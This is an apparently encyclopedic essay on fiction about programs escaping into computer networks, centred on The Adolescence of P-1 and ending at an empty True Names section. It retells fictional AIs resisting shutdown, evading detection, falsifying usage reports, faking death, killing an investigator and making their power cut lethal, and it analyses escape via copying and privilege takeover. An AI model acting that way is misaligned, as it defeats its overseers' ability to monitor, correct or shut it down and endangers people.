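# AI escape into computer networks in fiction, from The Adolescence of P-1 to Transcendence

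## Networks, worms and the first runaway programs in fiction, 1946 to 1975

The escape of a computer program into a network is a recurring plot in science fiction. "Escape" here means that a program comes to run on computers that its makers or owners did not choose and cannot easily clear it from. The program starts on one machine, where its makers can watch it and turn it off. It then finds a connection to other machines and copies or spreads itself across them, so that switching off a single computer no longer stops it. The program may be a mind that people built or an upload, a human mind copied into a computer. Thomas Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977) is an early book with the whole plot, and the film *Transcendence* (2014) is a later version.

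In the three decades before Ryan's *The Adolescence of P-1*, most writers who developed parts of this plot wrote about either a machine that thinks or a program that copies itself, and hardly any combined the two.

### Mainframes, telephone lines and copying programs

In the 1960s, universities, banks and government departments usually used a mainframe, a large central computer that many people shared. At first, users queued to hand in stacks of punched cards and came back later for the printed results. Time-sharing replaced the queue by giving each user a fraction of a second in turn, so quickly that dozens of people at separate terminals could work as if each had the machine alone. The terminals could be in other buildings, and many connected to the computer over a telephone line.

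On a mainframe shared by strangers, a controlling program called the supervisor kept their work separate. It scheduled jobs, allocated memory and stopped one user's program from overwriting another's. The processor enforced this separation with two modes. Every instruction could run in privileged mode, but ordinary mode blocked those that controlled memory protection, disks and communication lines. Only the supervisor ran in privileged mode. Other programs had to go through it to write to a disk or open a line, so a program that took over the supervisor would control the whole machine.

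Computers could also telephone each other. A modem turns data into tones for an ordinary telephone line, and a second modem turns them back into data. The Bell 103, a common American model of the 1960s, sent 300 bits, or about thirty characters, a second, so a program of 100,000 characters took nearly an hour to send. With an automatic dialling unit, a computer could place calls as well as answer them. But for a program to spread this way, the receiving computer had to run it as a job, not just store it as text, a step that fiction of the period tends to treat only briefly.

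Worms and viruses are both programs that copy themselves. A worm copies itself from computer to computer over a network and runs on its own, while a virus attaches itself to other programs and runs when somebody runs them. In OSnews' *Interview with Ray Tomlinson on Creeper/Reaper* (2014), Tomlinson, the engineer who invented network e-mail, said the difference is that a worm carries itself and a virus needs a carrier such as a floppy disk. Early fiction uses "virus" for both.

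### Machines that thought and stayed where they were

Will F. Jenkins, better known as Murray Leinster, published *A Logic Named Joe* in the March 1946 issue of *Astounding Science Fiction*. Every home in the story has a "logic", a device with a screen and keys, which the Computer History Museum compares to a personal computer. A line connects each logic to a "tank", a building full of recorded facts and broadcasts, and the tanks connect to one another across the country. People use their logics to make calls, watch programmes, check share prices and keep accounts. Relays in the tank make each connection, and censor circuits block questions that public policy forbids.

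Joe is a logic with a manufacturing fault too small for the factory's gauges to detect. The fault makes it an individual without malice that wants to do a logic's work as well as possible. When a family leaves it switched on one Sunday, it remotely explores the tank, disables the censor circuits and sets up a service through which every logic will answer any question. A maintenance man jokingly asks how to get rid of his wife, and the screen gives him a recipe for poisoned soup. A fourteen-year-old gets plans for a counterfeiting machine. Over the next day, thieves commit fifty-four well-planned robberies beyond the normal number.

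Joe itself never leaves the flat; only its commands travel. When the father turns it off at seven in the evening, the new service stops everywhere at once. On Monday the children turn it on again and the trouble resumes. The narrator, a repairman, eventually asks a coin-operated logic where to find a machine with such powers. Logics cannot give false answers, so it supplies the address, and he unplugs Joe and puts it in his cellar.

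Joe does not escape, since switching off one machine is enough to stop it. But Leinster had already seen why a network might be harder to switch off than a single machine. Before anyone suspects Joe, the repairman begs the technicians to shut down the tank. They refuse because it does the computing for every business office and distributes 94 per cent of all broadcasts. Without it, people would have to go back to a kind of civilization that they no longer know how to run. Nearly every later version of the plot repeated this argument, with much less comedy.

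In Arthur C. Clarke's "Dial F for Frankenstein", a short story of the mid-1960s later collected in *The Wind from the Sun* (1972), the mind is a network rather than a single machine. Every telephone in the world rings at the same moment, and over lunch a group of telephone engineers try to work out why. Satellites have just joined the world's automatic exchanges into one system. One engineer suggests that the system now has at least as many switches as a brain has cells, that it has woken up, and that the ringing was its newborn cry. As reports come in of other equipment going wrong, the engineers realise that somebody has to turn off the satellites, and that it is too late. The mind is the telephone network itself, with no program that could be copied and no place to escape to. Clarke explains its waking only by its size, which is a thin explanation because an exchange connects callers but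 has no obvious means of learning anything from them.

In *Colossus* (1966), by the British novelist D. F. Jones, the network is a single line between two computers. The United States gives control of its nuclear missiles to Colossus, a computer sealed inside a mountain so that neither enemies nor American officials can interfere with it. Soon after its makers turn it on, Colossus reports that the Soviet Union has a similar machine, Guardian, and demands a connection to it. The two machines begin with elementary arithmetic and before long are exchanging mathematics that no human can follow. Their governments become alarmed and cut the line, but they restore it after the machines launch missiles.

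Colossus and the computer linked to it can both think, but neither leaves its own hardware. They exchange messages over the link and come to act as one machine. Colossus is impossible to switch off because it is protected by rock and can destroy cities, not because it has copied itself elsewhere. Its makers put it inside the rock because they worried about intruders, and they did not worry that the machine might escape.

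These three minds are all hardware. Joe is a flaw in a component, Colossus is an installation, and Clarke's newborn mind consists of telephone exchanges. None of them can leave its machinery, because none is a program that could be sent over a wire.

### A program that dials at random

The idea of a thing that copies itself came to computing from mathematics and from games. The mathematician John von Neumann lectured in 1949 on automata that reproduce, and the lectures were published in 1966. Programmers at Bell Telephone Laboratories turned the idea into a game on an IBM 7090 mainframe. As McIlroy, Morris and Vyssotsky explain in *Darwin*, each player wrote a "species" of programs, and all the species shared one stretch of memory, called the arena. Whichever program had control tried to copy itself into an unoccupied part of the arena, destroying its rivals to do so. *Darwin* programs could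 not leave the arena, so they could not spread to other computers.

Gregory Benford's "The Scarred Man" features such a program with access to a telephone. Benford wrote the story as a young physicist at the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California. The magazine *Venture* published it in May 1970, and he later republished it with an afterword as *The Scarred Man Returns*. Two employees of a giant computer company, Sapiro and Garner, want to get rich. Garner has found a way to make a computer interrupt one customer's calculation, spend five or ten seconds on something else, and charge the time to that customer. The time stolen on one machine is worth little, so Sapiro looks for a way to reach all of the machines.

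His program makes the computer dial a seven-digit telephone number at random. If a person answers, it hangs up. If a computer of the same type answers, it sends an order to run a job at the expense of whoever is using that machine, then transmits itself as the job, so that both computers are dialling. Each places a call about every twenty minutes, and Garner calculates that the program will reach half the company's machines in North America in five months.

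Garner's estimate is reasonable for a company of that size. If 8,000 of the ten million seven-digit numbers belong to suitable computers, and a machine dials every twenty minutes, or 72 times a day, the first machine needs about seventeen days on average to find a second. Every new machine dials too, so the number of infected machines doubles roughly every twelve days, and half of the 8,000 have the program after about five months. The estimate's one flaw is that in North America a seven-digit number reaches only telephones in the caller's own area. Random dialling across the continent would have taken ten digits and produced a thousand times as many wrong numbers.

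Sapiro calls the program VIRUS, though by the modern definition it is a worm, because it travels by itself and doesn't attach to anything. It has no mind, and its only purpose is to waste time at unpredictable moments so that customers will blame the hardware. Sapiro and Garner then leave the company and sell the cure, VACCINE, which deletes the program from a customer's machine. They never run out of work, because sooner or later a computer they have not cleaned telephones a clean one and infects it again. This is the first of these stories in which switching off or repairing one machine has no lasting effect solely because the program copies itself. The scheme ends because Garner betrays Sapiro, and years later the company's killers find Sapiro in an Antarctic bar.

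In the afterword, dated 1999, Benford recalls testing the idea in 1969. He wrote a few lines of Fortran, a programming language for scientific work, that made the laboratory's computer copy them into other programs on their way to a certain terminal. Within a day the lines had spread to a good deal of unrelated code, and he sent a message telling people what to delete. Because his program attached itself to others, it was a virus, unlike the worm in the story. Benford also remembers repeating the trick that year in messages to Los Alamos over the new ARPANET. That date is doubtful, because the network had only four sites at the end of 1969, and neither Livermore nor Los Alamos was one of them. He may have confused two episodes, and there seems to be no record of either from the time.

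### Creeper on the ARPANET

Benford's fictional computers had to dial at random because no permanent network joined them. The ARPANET, forerunner of the internet, was the start of such a network. The US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency paid for it, and its first four sites, in late 1969, were the University of California's campuses in Los Angeles and Santa Barbara, the Stanford Research Institute and the University of Utah. At each site a small computer, the Interface Message Processor, passed data on to the next in short blocks. These processors constantly told each other which routes were working. One that had lost its program could load a new copy from a neighbour, so in a limited way software already moved around the network as needed. Shoch and Hupp (1982), in *The "Worm" Programs*, list both the routing updates and the reloading among the precursors of their own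 experiments at Xerox, which took the name "worm" from a novel.

Bob Thomas wrote Creeper in 1971 at the engineering firm Bolt Beranek and Newman. It ran under TENEX, a time-sharing system. Tomlinson also worked on TENEX, according to EBSCO's *Tomlinson Sends the First E-Mail*. Creeper would start to print a file, stop, find another TENEX computer, open a connection, transfer itself with its files and current state, and resume there. It then printed a line daring people to catch it. The SANS Internet Storm Center notes that it removed itself from each machine as it left. Thomas's Creeper therefore existed on only one machine at a time and could not multiply.

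Creeper had a practical purpose. Thomas was building RSEXEC, a system that would let a job move to whichever computer suited it best, such as one that already held the data or one on the West Coast, where it was still early morning and the machines were idle. Creeper showed that a running program could move between computers. A later simulation of air traffic control used the same idea, moving whole regions of its imaginary airspace from one computer to another while it ran.

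Tomlinson wrote a second version of Creeper that sometimes copied itself instead of moving. He told OSnews that he was probably thinking of an analysis that finds a sign of more data elsewhere and creates a copy of itself to handle it. He also saw that a program might go on copying itself forever if it didn't detect that it had already visited a site. So he wrote Reaper, which searched the network for Creepers and shut them down. It was hard to tell when Reaper had finished, but there were so few machines that it could visit them all.

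Creeper, which popular histories often call the first computer virus, did not break into any computers. It could only reach those that already had RSEXEC, which the operators had agreed to install. Thomas and his colleagues ran the program only a few times, mostly on their own machines, and Tomlinson remembered no damage. He estimated that it could have visited 28 computers at most. Even that looks high for 1971, when the whole ARPANET had fewer than twenty sites, and he was recalling it more than forty years later. Novelists didn't need Creeper to get the idea, because Benford's story about a much more intrusive program had been published a year earlier.

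### HARLIE and the telephone link

David Gerrold's novel *When HARLIE Was One* (1972) contains both a thinking machine and a travelling program. HARLIE is an artificial mind raised by Auberson, a psychologist. When HARLIE learns that the company may switch it off, it fights back mainly by arguing and by making itself useful. It designs an even more powerful computer that the company will want to build, and does not try to escape to another machine.

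The travelling program comes up in conversation, when a colleague tells Auberson about a program named VIRUS. It dials telephone numbers at random until it reaches another computer, installs itself there and erases itself from the first. 3OHA's *Malware in 1970s science fiction* (2022), a survey by Juan Tapiador, reproduces the passage and treats VIRUS as essentially Benford's program. But Benford's program multiplies as it spreads, whereas VIRUS, like Creeper, can never become more numerous because it deletes itself from each computer it leaves.

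In other ways Gerrold's characters go further than Benford's. They point out that the program's author could give it a directory of computers' numbers so that it need not dial at random, which removes the weakness in Sapiro's scheme. It could also look for particular machines, search their files and report back. One character proposes leaving out the telephone link, a defence later writers would call an air gap. The objection is that without a two-way link the data banks would be too inefficient to be worth having. VACCINE doesn't solve the problem either, because somebody can always write a VIRUS that resists it.

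It is uncertain how much of this appeared in the first printing. May (1994), in *Brunner vs. Gerrold on "worms" and "viruses"*, recalled reading that Gerrold and his publisher had cut the virus section from the 1972 book and restored some of it in later printings, once there was public interest in such programs, but warned that this memory might be faulty. Mullins (2019), in *Antedating "virus" of the computer type*, reports contrary evidence that the *Oxford English Dictionary* dates the computing sense of "virus" to Gerrold's novel in 1972. This evidence is conclusive only if the dictionary's editors read an early copy. A passage quoted in 3OHA, in which the characters speak of "WORMS", is weaker evidence still, because the quotation does not indicate which edition it comes from and Gerrold revised the novel in 1988, long after the word had become common.

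It is similarly unclear who thought of the idea first. Benford believes that Gerrold picked it up from "The Scarred Man", and Gerrold's character mentions a science-fiction writer who once wrote a story about it. But in a 2014 preface, Gerrold recalled that a programmer had told him about VIRUS and VACCINE as a joke in the late summer of 1968. If he remembered correctly, the joke was circulating before Benford wrote his Fortran program. Both men gave their accounts decades after the events, and both accounts could be true.

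### Brunner's tapeworm

John Brunner's *The Shockwave Rider* (1975) is set in an America that runs on a single data network. Nick Haflinger, who has fled a secret government school for gifted children, survives by changing identities, keying instructions into the network from any push-button telephone. His most powerful tools are "tapeworms", which Brunner named after the parasite, with its head and long chain of segments. His characters also call them "worms", a term computer scientists later adopted.

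Haflinger writes or rewrites several of the worms. One protects a telephone service to which people can confess in private. If the authorities attack the service, the worm scrambles traffic on the network. This threat works only as long as the authorities cannot risk losing their data. Haflinger notices that large organisations are making massive back-up copies, as if somebody were preparing to let the network crash and then restore it. So he writes a replacement that nobody can remove without dismantling the network. His last worm opens the government's files to everyone, including records of its bribes and its experiments on children, and sends the details of particular crimes to their victims.

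The passages that Shoch and Hupp quote from the novel explain why nobody can kill Brunner's worm. It is a distributed program, meaning that its segments run on many computers at once and no single machine holds it. If one segment goes dead, a counterpart survives in storage at another station, and the worm divides and sends a duplicate head to collect the spare parts and put them back in place. Sapiro's VIRUS also survived local cleaning, but only when an infected machine happened to dial a clean one, whereas Brunner's worm is designed to repair itself. An official in the novel concludes that nothing short of "demolishing the net" will stop it. Leinster's technicians faced the same choice in his 1946 story, where they could not turn off the tank because everyone needed it. Haflinger builds his worm to depend on this reluctance to shut down a system that everyone needs.

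As a last resort, the government orders a nuclear strike on the town that shelters him, but he gets into the military computers in time to call back the plane, and the worm stays in the network.

Brunner's worm has no mind. It does what Haflinger designed it to do, so the victory belongs to him. In one of the lines that Shoch and Hupp reproduce, though, Haflinger admits that he no longer knows exactly what is in the worm, because it adds to itself automatically as it works its way into places he had never guessed at. Brunner doesn't develop the idea, and the worm continues to serve Haflinger's politics. Two years later, Thomas Ryan wrote about a program that could learn and that also grew beyond its author's knowledge.

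## The Adolescence of P-1 (1977) and the takeover of mainframes by telephone line

Thomas Ryan was a troubleshooter in the computer industry, and *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977) seems to be his only novel. The story begins in 1974, spans about three years, and involves mainframes like those many of its first readers used at work. Gregory Burgess, a student at the University of Waterloo in Ontario, writes a program to take over other people's computers and loses control of it. When the program contacts him more than two years later, it is running on about 20,000 machines and speaks fluent English.

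Kirkus Reviews (1977) found the technical passages almost impossible to follow at times and told readers not to mind. The passages are still worth some effort, because Ryan tries to explain how the program gets into each machine and why it keeps spreading.

### Getting control of one mainframe

Gregory is drifting through liberal arts courses when friends show him the university's computer, an IBM System/360. He switches to computer science and becomes obsessed with taking over the machine. Byrd explains in *Science Fiction's Intelligent Computers* (*BYTE*, September 1981) that Gregory has to set his program's status word to zero so that the hardware will treat the program as the supervisor.

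The status word was a real feature of the 360, a string of 64 bits that recorded the state of the running program. One bit showed whether the program was in ordinary mode (1) or privileged mode (0). Four more held a key, which had to match the key on a block of memory before the program could write there, though a key of zero worked for every block. Others controlled which devices could interrupt the program, and setting them to zero blocked those interrupts. A program with zeros in all these places could execute any instruction and write anywhere in memory. But Gregory cannot want all 64 bits to be zero, because the last 24 gave the address of the next instruction.

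Only a privileged program could load a new status word. To gain that privilege, an ordinary program had to call a supervisor service that mishandled the request and handed back control without returning to ordinary mode. Operating systems of the 1960s had many such faults. IBM did not adopt a policy of repairing them until 1973, and then only in a newer system than most 360s ran. So Gregory's aim is realistic for 1974, although Byrd complains that Ryan never meaningfully describes the method.

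Accounts of the novel disagree about which 360 model Gregory attacks at Waterloo. Byrd says it is a Model 75, while others say it is the much smaller Model 30. Byrd is probably right, since the real university had a Model 75 in those years. An early scene quoted in SF Potpourri's *1977 near-future thriller still relevant in 2014* (2014) mentions a computer with just under three megabytes of storage. If that is the Waterloo machine, it cannot be a Model 30, which held at most 64 kilobytes.

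### Learning from matchboxes

After several near misses, the university expels Gregory. He is still working on the problem when a friend mentions an article in *Scientific American* about teaching matchboxes to play tic-tac-toe. Martin Gardner, the magazine's mathematical games columnist, did publish such an article in March 1962. It described a device that the British researcher Donald Michie had made from about 300 matchboxes filled with coloured beads.

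Michie's device had a matchbox for each position it could face on its turn, and each box held beads in a different colour for each square it could play. To make a move, the operator found the right box, shook it and took out a bead without looking. The bead's colour decided the move, and he kept the bead beside its box until the game was over. If the device lost, he removed those beads. If it won, he put them back and added more of the same colours.

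Suppose a box offers three moves and holds four beads for each, so each move has a 4 in 12, or 33 per cent, chance. In Ryan's version the operator adds one bead for the chosen move after a win and removes one after a loss. One loss lowers that move's chance to 3 in 11, or 27 per cent, while a win at the start raises it to 5 in 13, or 38 per cent. After four losses without a win, the move has no beads left and can never be chosen again. The operator often removes a bead for a good move because of a blunder later in the same game. But bad moves lose more often, so over many games their beads run out first.

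Gregory's friend wrongly says the boxes hold beads of only two colours, for yes and no, but he gets the principle right and compares it to training a dog. Gregory applies this principle to attacks on the supervisor. His program tries a subroutine, a short piece of code for one task, and rates it by the result. It replaces subroutines that prove useless with others from a library that fills almost four reels of magnetic tape. Byrd calculated that four such reels would hold about 800,000 lines, which would take Gregory about thirty years to write at a hundred lines every working day.

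Operating systems are also harder to learn from than tic-tac-toe. The matchboxes win or lose a game every few minutes, and even a beginner sometimes wins by luck. A supervisor responds to most failed attacks by cancelling the job, so the program learns little about which attempt came closest. Byrd thought the technique was good for tic-tac-toe and not much else, but he conceded that Ryan uses it only to speed up Gregory's search for a way in, not to explain the mind that comes later.

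### Two goals and four parts

Gregory rents time on a 360 at a service bureau, a company that sells the use of its computer, and this time his program cracks the supervisor. He then has the bureau's machine submit the program to other computers over telephone lines and takes those over too.

Real mainframes accepted jobs sent down the line from a branch office or another computer centre and queued them with the rest. Gregory's program therefore arrives as an ordinary job and attacks the supervisor only once the receiving computer runs it. In Benford's "The Scarred Man", one computer telephones another and simply instructs it to run the program. Ryan separates the routine step of running a program on a distant machine from the unusual step of gaining control of that machine.

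Gregory still has to choose each target himself, so he writes a second program, The System, to do it for him. Its first goal is to acquire as much storage (then the term for a computer's working memory) as it can without disturbing the owner's work. It has to learn how best to break into supervisors and how to recognise and cross lines to other computers. Its other goal is to avoid detection. In a passage that Byrd quotes, Gregory intends it to "delete itself entirely in the interest of the host's operation" if necessary.

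Byrd lists four parts. One takes over supervisors. An acquisition routine obtains the storage, and Byrd infers that it replaces the real supervisor. The "routine analyzer" works out what any block of machine instructions does. The "routine generator" does the reverse, producing machine instructions to perform a given function, an ability Ryan calls creativity.

With the analyzer and the generator, The System can rewrite itself by working out what one of its routines is for and writing a better one. This is the hardest part of the novel to believe. Alan Turing had proved in 1936 that no general method can tell, for every program, even whether it will ever stop. An analyzer that handled only common cases might still have been useful, but turning a statement of what is wanted into working instructions was most of a programmer's job, and Ryan has a 21-year-old automate it alone on rented computer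 time.

### A hundred and fourteen computers

Gregory releases The System into a large Chicago network at 3:45 on 14 September 1974. He can type a command to make it report its progress. The last report he receives, which Palo Alto Networks' *Cybersecurity Canon Candidate Book Review* (2018) reproduces, shows 114 systems and 266,098K of storage, or about 2.3 megabytes per computer.

Byrd says this took two days, and Kirkus Reviews says one. Two days is the safer figure because Byrd's summary is longer and gives the hour of the release, but the telephone lines were fast enough for either. If The System carries the whole library of subroutines, the 800,000 lines come to roughly three megabytes of machine code, or 24 million bits, at four bytes a line. A good modem of the time sent 4,800 bits a second, so one copy takes about 83 minutes. If every captured computer then captures another, the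 number doubles every 83 minutes and passes 114 at the seventh doubling, in less than ten hours. With the 300-bit-per-second modems of the 1960s, a single copy would have taken 22 hours.

Gregory, now frightened, sends in a second program to destroy The System. The attempt fails, but The System stops responding, and Gregory concludes that it has been destroyed. However, he had instructed it to avoid detection, and it would be easy to detect if it kept printing reports at a terminal. He also cannot rely on his instruction that it delete itself for the good of the host, because The System can rewrite the code that contains that instruction.

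### Twenty thousand computers

Over the next two years The System adjusts its own code, gets into telephone switching equipment and works out what could destroy it, chiefly power failures and people. When it controls 7,700 systems, it starts a history file, a record of past decisions to guide later ones. The file grows until it needs two dozen of those systems and 115 megabytes, according to the passage that SF Potpourri quotes.

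According to Palo Alto Networks, P-1, as The System comes to call itself, falsifies the reports of computer use and even turns off indicator lights that might give it away. Because it is inside the banks' computers, it can also hide the cost of its telephone calls. In *Fiction->History*, a message to a mailing list on the history of the internet, Sheldon (2015) recalled doubting the story in 1977. Sheldon knew one mainframe operating system well and was sure that nobody could take it over as Gregory does. Sheldon thought the networking was reasonable, but found it hardest to believe that armies of administrators would never cross-check anything and would approve bills without thinking.

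P-1 also finds the name Gregory Burgess in the comments in its own code. A computer drops these notes for human readers when it translates a program into machine instructions, so P-1 must have found the original text on somebody's disk or tape. Late in 1976 the mainframe at American File Drawer, where Gregory now works as a programmer, suspends its work and prints a message. The PorPor Books Blog's *Book Review* gives it as "CALL GREGORY". He assumes someone at another terminal is playing a joke, until he types the old command and gets a report of 20,195 systems and 5,805 megabytes.

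The average is now 0.29 megabytes per computer, an eighth of what it was in 1974. Perhaps the first machines were large ones in well-connected computer centres, and P-1 reached smaller ones later. With so little space, most of them could not hold a three-megabyte program, let alone the history file, so P-1 has to be a distributed program, like Brunner's worm. It proves this to Gregory and his colleagues by switching the computer in front of them off and then on again, which it could not have done if it were running only on that machine.

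Hardly any of these computers could have been on the ARPANET, which joined only about a hundred in 1977. Palo Alto Networks places P-1's machines there, but Ryan's novel depends on the much larger and less orderly collection of telephone links that businesses had set up for their own use. Those links existed, but Ryan's assumption that they all joined up is weak. Many mainframes of the period had no outside line, and many others were connected only to their own terminals, so a program could have taken over one company's computers and had no way to reach the next company's.

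### From two goals to a mind

P-1 tells Gregory its theory that it became conscious because looking for more resources was enough like hunger, and avoiding detection enough like fear, for a mind to grow from them once it had enough storage. A Goodreads reviewer of *The Adolescence of P-1* sees the same two drives in the character, describing it as haughty and aggressive because it wants everything and paranoid because it must hide.

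Everything P-1 does later follows from two harmless-looking instructions that a student wrote to get free computer time. Nobody gives it an ambition to rule or a hatred of people. This is the book's best idea as psychology, but it is much weaker as an account of how P-1 comes to understand anything, because a drive like hunger might make an animal search for food but wouldn't teach it English.

Ryan explains that P-1 learns by reading the full texts of books and newspapers, which are stored in machines it controls because publishers have begun to set type by computer. Its reading includes three daily papers and all of Shakespeare, Twain and Wodehouse. The Canadian novelist Robert J. Sawyer quotes this passage in a blog post, also titled *The Adolescence of P-1* (Sawyer, 2009), and objects that Ryan has skipped the hard part, which is how such a program understands even a single word. The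 question led Sawyer to write *Wake*, a novel in which a mind on the World Wide Web has to build common ground with people before it can make sense of their language.

### Why P-1 wants a single machine

After spreading to 20,000 computers, P-1 wants to gather itself into one. A reader on Goodreads objects that a mind on a network would never do this. The objection is a good one, because being scattered protected P-1 from Gregory's destruct routine.

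Speed is one reason for P-1 to take the risk, because it has to wait for the telephone line whenever it needs data from another computer. A 360 Model 75 could fetch eight bytes from its own memory in less than a millionth of a second. Sending the same eight bytes over a 4,800-bit-per-second line took about thirteen thousandths of a second, more than ten thousand times as long.

P-1 has found a scientist, Wilfred Hundley, whose work on memory at very low temperatures could solve this problem. The new memory, Crysto, is faster than any existing kind, and a single unit could hold four gigabytes, enough for the whole program. That is less than the 5.8 gigabytes P-1 has on the network, but some of that storage must hold duplicates that P-1 would no longer need.

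The other reason is safety. P-1 runs entirely on machines that other people own and could switch off, replace or lose to a power cut. It has detected signs of Pi Delta, a secret military centre in West Virginia with three linked computers of a model more powerful than any real 360. The centre simulates battles, works on codes and can supply itself for long periods. P-1 already controls two computers that seem to be connected to Pi Delta, and it tries to get in through them. Pi Delta's security staff notice the attempt almost at once, and military investigators begin looking for the intruder.

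P-1 needs people to build a new kind of memory and to get inside a guarded building, because it can do neither by telephone. It finds Gregory and supplies money. He and his wife, Linda, recruit Hundley and set up a company to develop Crysto. Meanwhile Burke, a Navy investigator, realises that the intruder at Pi Delta is a program and traces it to Gregory. Under threat of arrest, Gregory and Hundley go to West Virginia and persuade P-1 to work as the centre's security monitor, which gives it access to the building it wanted.

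P-1 compiles a profile of everyone it deals with and concludes from Burke's that he is dangerous. It has no weapon and cannot directly control his aircraft, so it changes what an air traffic controller sees on a screen. The controller gives the pilot wrong instructions, and the aircraft flies into the ground. P-1 kills Burke because its goal is to avoid detection and it now understands who is likely to threaten it. Ryan also saw that a program can do harm without controlling machinery if people act on what it shows them.

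### The siege

The military decides that P-1 is unstable and attacks the centre. P-1 tries to escape by microwave link, sending itself from antennas on the site to computers elsewhere, but the attackers find out and destroy the antennas. A standard digital trunk line of the period combined 24 telephone channels and carried about 1.5 million bits a second, so it would have needed nearly six hours to send four gigabytes. A microwave route could carry the traffic of many such lines at once, so P-1 might have needed less time, but it had given up its earlier presence on computers elsewhere.

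P-1 has had explosives placed around the building for this situation, and at first it uses them. It tells Gregory that it does not want to die. He and the others eventually persuade it to let the soldiers in so that nobody else is killed. The soldiers begin setting charges in the computer room and shoot Gregory when he tries to stop them. P-1 then detonates the remaining explosives, destroying the centre, the soldiers and apparently itself.

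Some months later Linda visits the computer room at Waterloo and types "p 1" at a terminal. She is about to leave when it prints "OOLCAY ITAY", Pig Latin for "cool it". According to Byrd, P-1 was only pretending to be dead. Either part of it got out before the antennas fell or it had never given up all its old machines, so the soldiers destroyed only the parts in the building. P-1's answer also suggests that it has learned from the siege, since it asks the one person who knows about it to keep quiet.

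### Byrd's objection and *The Two Faces of Tomorrow*

Byrd, who worked in academic computing at Indiana University, credited Ryan with considerable general knowledge of computers but complained that he either did not know about the problems of artificial intelligence or did not care. P-1 apparently knows no English and nothing about the world when it breaks away from its only teacher, yet it talks like a well-educated adult when it comes back. In 1981 nobody was close to writing a program that understood English as well as an eight-year-old. Existing self-taught programs, such as Arthur Samuel's draughts player, learned one narrow skill over thousands of games.

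Byrd also did not think that 20,000 computers would help. He estimated that P-1 had about 250 times the memory and speed of the largest computer of the time, the Control Data Cyber 205. To play perfect chess by examining every possible game, the Cyber would need at least 10<sup>105</sup> years. At 250 times the speed, P-1 would still need more than 10<sup>102</sup>. Byrd was equally unimpressed by a module for creativity. He agreed with the computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter that creativity and judgement result from the organisation of a whole system, not from any one part. Hofstadter's example was a computer that slowed down badly at about 35 users, although the number 35 did not appear anywhere in its software.

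Byrd preferred James P. Hogan's *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* (1979), for which Hogan had taken advice from Marvin Minsky, the director of MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory. In the novel, surveyors on the Moon in 2028 urgently ask TITAN, a computer network that serves the Earth and the Moon, to remove a small ridge. They expect earth-moving equipment in a few days. TITAN says it will finish in twenty-one minutes, then blows up the ridge, a few hundred feet from the surveyors, by bombing it with ore that a launcher more than a thousand miles away was firing into orbit.

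TITAN does what people ask but can't recognise results they would obviously not want. Hogan illustrates this with FISE, an experimental program that controls a simulated man in a kitchen. Told not to break eggs, the man puts a whole egg in the frying pan. When the programmers explain that he may break an egg in order to fry it, he crushes it in his fist over the pan. The researchers can either remove TITAN's limited intelligence or give it more, including some common sense. Raymond Dyer, the expert at the centre of the book, fears that a more capable TITAN might begin to protect its own existence. If it came to see people as a threat, it would experiment until it found something that worked against them.

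They decide to find out on a space station, away from Earth. There they install a separate computer, Spartacus, with many processors, an instinct for survival and a fleet of small flying machines for repairs. Then they attack it, first by switching off one of its main processors and later by more direct means. The station acts as an air gap because Spartacus, whatever it learns, cannot reach the computers that people depend on. Even so, the safeguards prove inadequate. The last resort is to knock out the power source, but Spartacus arranges things so that this would also kill the people on board. The fighting damages the station so badly that both sides have to cooperate to save it, and they do.

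Spartacus never escapes, but the experiment with it tests what Gregory should have tested before September 1974, whether he could shut his program down. He first tries his destruct routine when the program is already running on other people's computers, where he can't isolate it or start again. Byrd preferred Hogan because Spartacus earns its abilities. Experts set it increasingly difficult problems, and by the end it knows a great deal about defending itself but, as far as Byrd could tell, no English.

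Ryan's idea that P-1 learned English by reading was a better guess than Byrd allowed. Byrd was certain that this was impossible, even with a teacher, but language models now learn English largely by predicting the next word in enormous collections of text, starting with no understanding of any of the words. P-1 even has enough storage for a small language model. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which could write fairly coherent paragraphs, consists of 1.5 billion weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. At two bytes each, they occupy about three gigabytes. Byrd was right, though, that Ryan was wrong about the scale. If each of P-1's machines carried out 200,000 instructions a second, a reasonable average for 360s, together they managed about four billion. Training GPT-2 took roughly 10<sup>21</sup> operations, which would have taken them about 8,000 years, not counting time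 spent waiting for telephone lines.

Byrd suggested that Ryan could have made the book more plausible by setting it in the 1990s, making Gregory a genius and replacing the IBM 360s with IBM 390s. IBM did release a System/390 in 1990.

### Readers and a television film

Other readers minded the science less. A *New York Times* notice, reproduced on PaperBackSwap's page for the novel, praised the idea of the computer as a child with awesome powers and the emotions of a baby. Kirkus Reviews found P-1 "outrageously fetching". Reviewers liked the human characters less. One on Goodreads finds Gregory's success with women implausible, and The PorPor Books Blog attributes his fashion-model girlfriend to wish-fulfilment for geeks. Other Goodreads reviewers credit the book with starting careers in computing, including a machine-learning specialist at a defence company who first read it at school in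 1980.

The Canadian broadcaster CBC adapted the novel as *Hide and Seek*, a 56-minute television film that TMDB's *Hide and Seek (1984)* dates to July 1984. Gregory is now at a Toronto high school, where his friends call him "Hacker", and home computers appear alongside the mainframes. His program becomes self-aware, spreads to other systems and gets into a nuclear power station's computer. TMDB calls this an accident, but according to B&S About Movies' *Hide and Seek (1984)* (2021), the program intends to use the station as a weapon against humanity.

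Some viewers have dismissed the film as a copy of *WarGames* (1983), in which a teenager with a home computer dials into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. B&S About Movies accepts that the success of *WarGames* prompted the CBC to make the film, but points out that Ryan's novel came first. The film's changes to the novel still bring P-1 closer to *WarGames*. In the novel, the program spends most of its life in the computers of banks, publishers and airlines, hiding among payrolls and telephone bills, and wants a secure building mainly so that nobody can switch it off.

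## True Names (1981) and the forgotten program that grew inside government computers

Gregory Burgess knew he had released P-1 and tried to destroy it within days, but the program in Vernor Vinge's *True Names* (1981) escapes from people who think they have already got rid of it. A team at the National Security Agency (NSA), the American codebreaking service, writes a small version, managers cancel the work, and somebody probably leaves a copy running. By the time investigators notice, it has altered nearly a third of the government programs they can check.

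Vinge taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University and wrote the novella between June 1979 and January 1980. *True Risks?*, Janet Abbate's essay on the book and its readers, retells his account of where the novella came from. He had logged in anonymously to a computer when a stranger, also anonymous, started a conversation through TALK, a program that let two users type to each other. Each tried to find out the other's name. Vinge finally gave up and said he had to go, because he was really a personality simulator and would give himself away if he kept talking. The novella reverses the situation, since its villain, the Mailman, is a program that everyone takes for a person with odd habits.

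### The Other Plane

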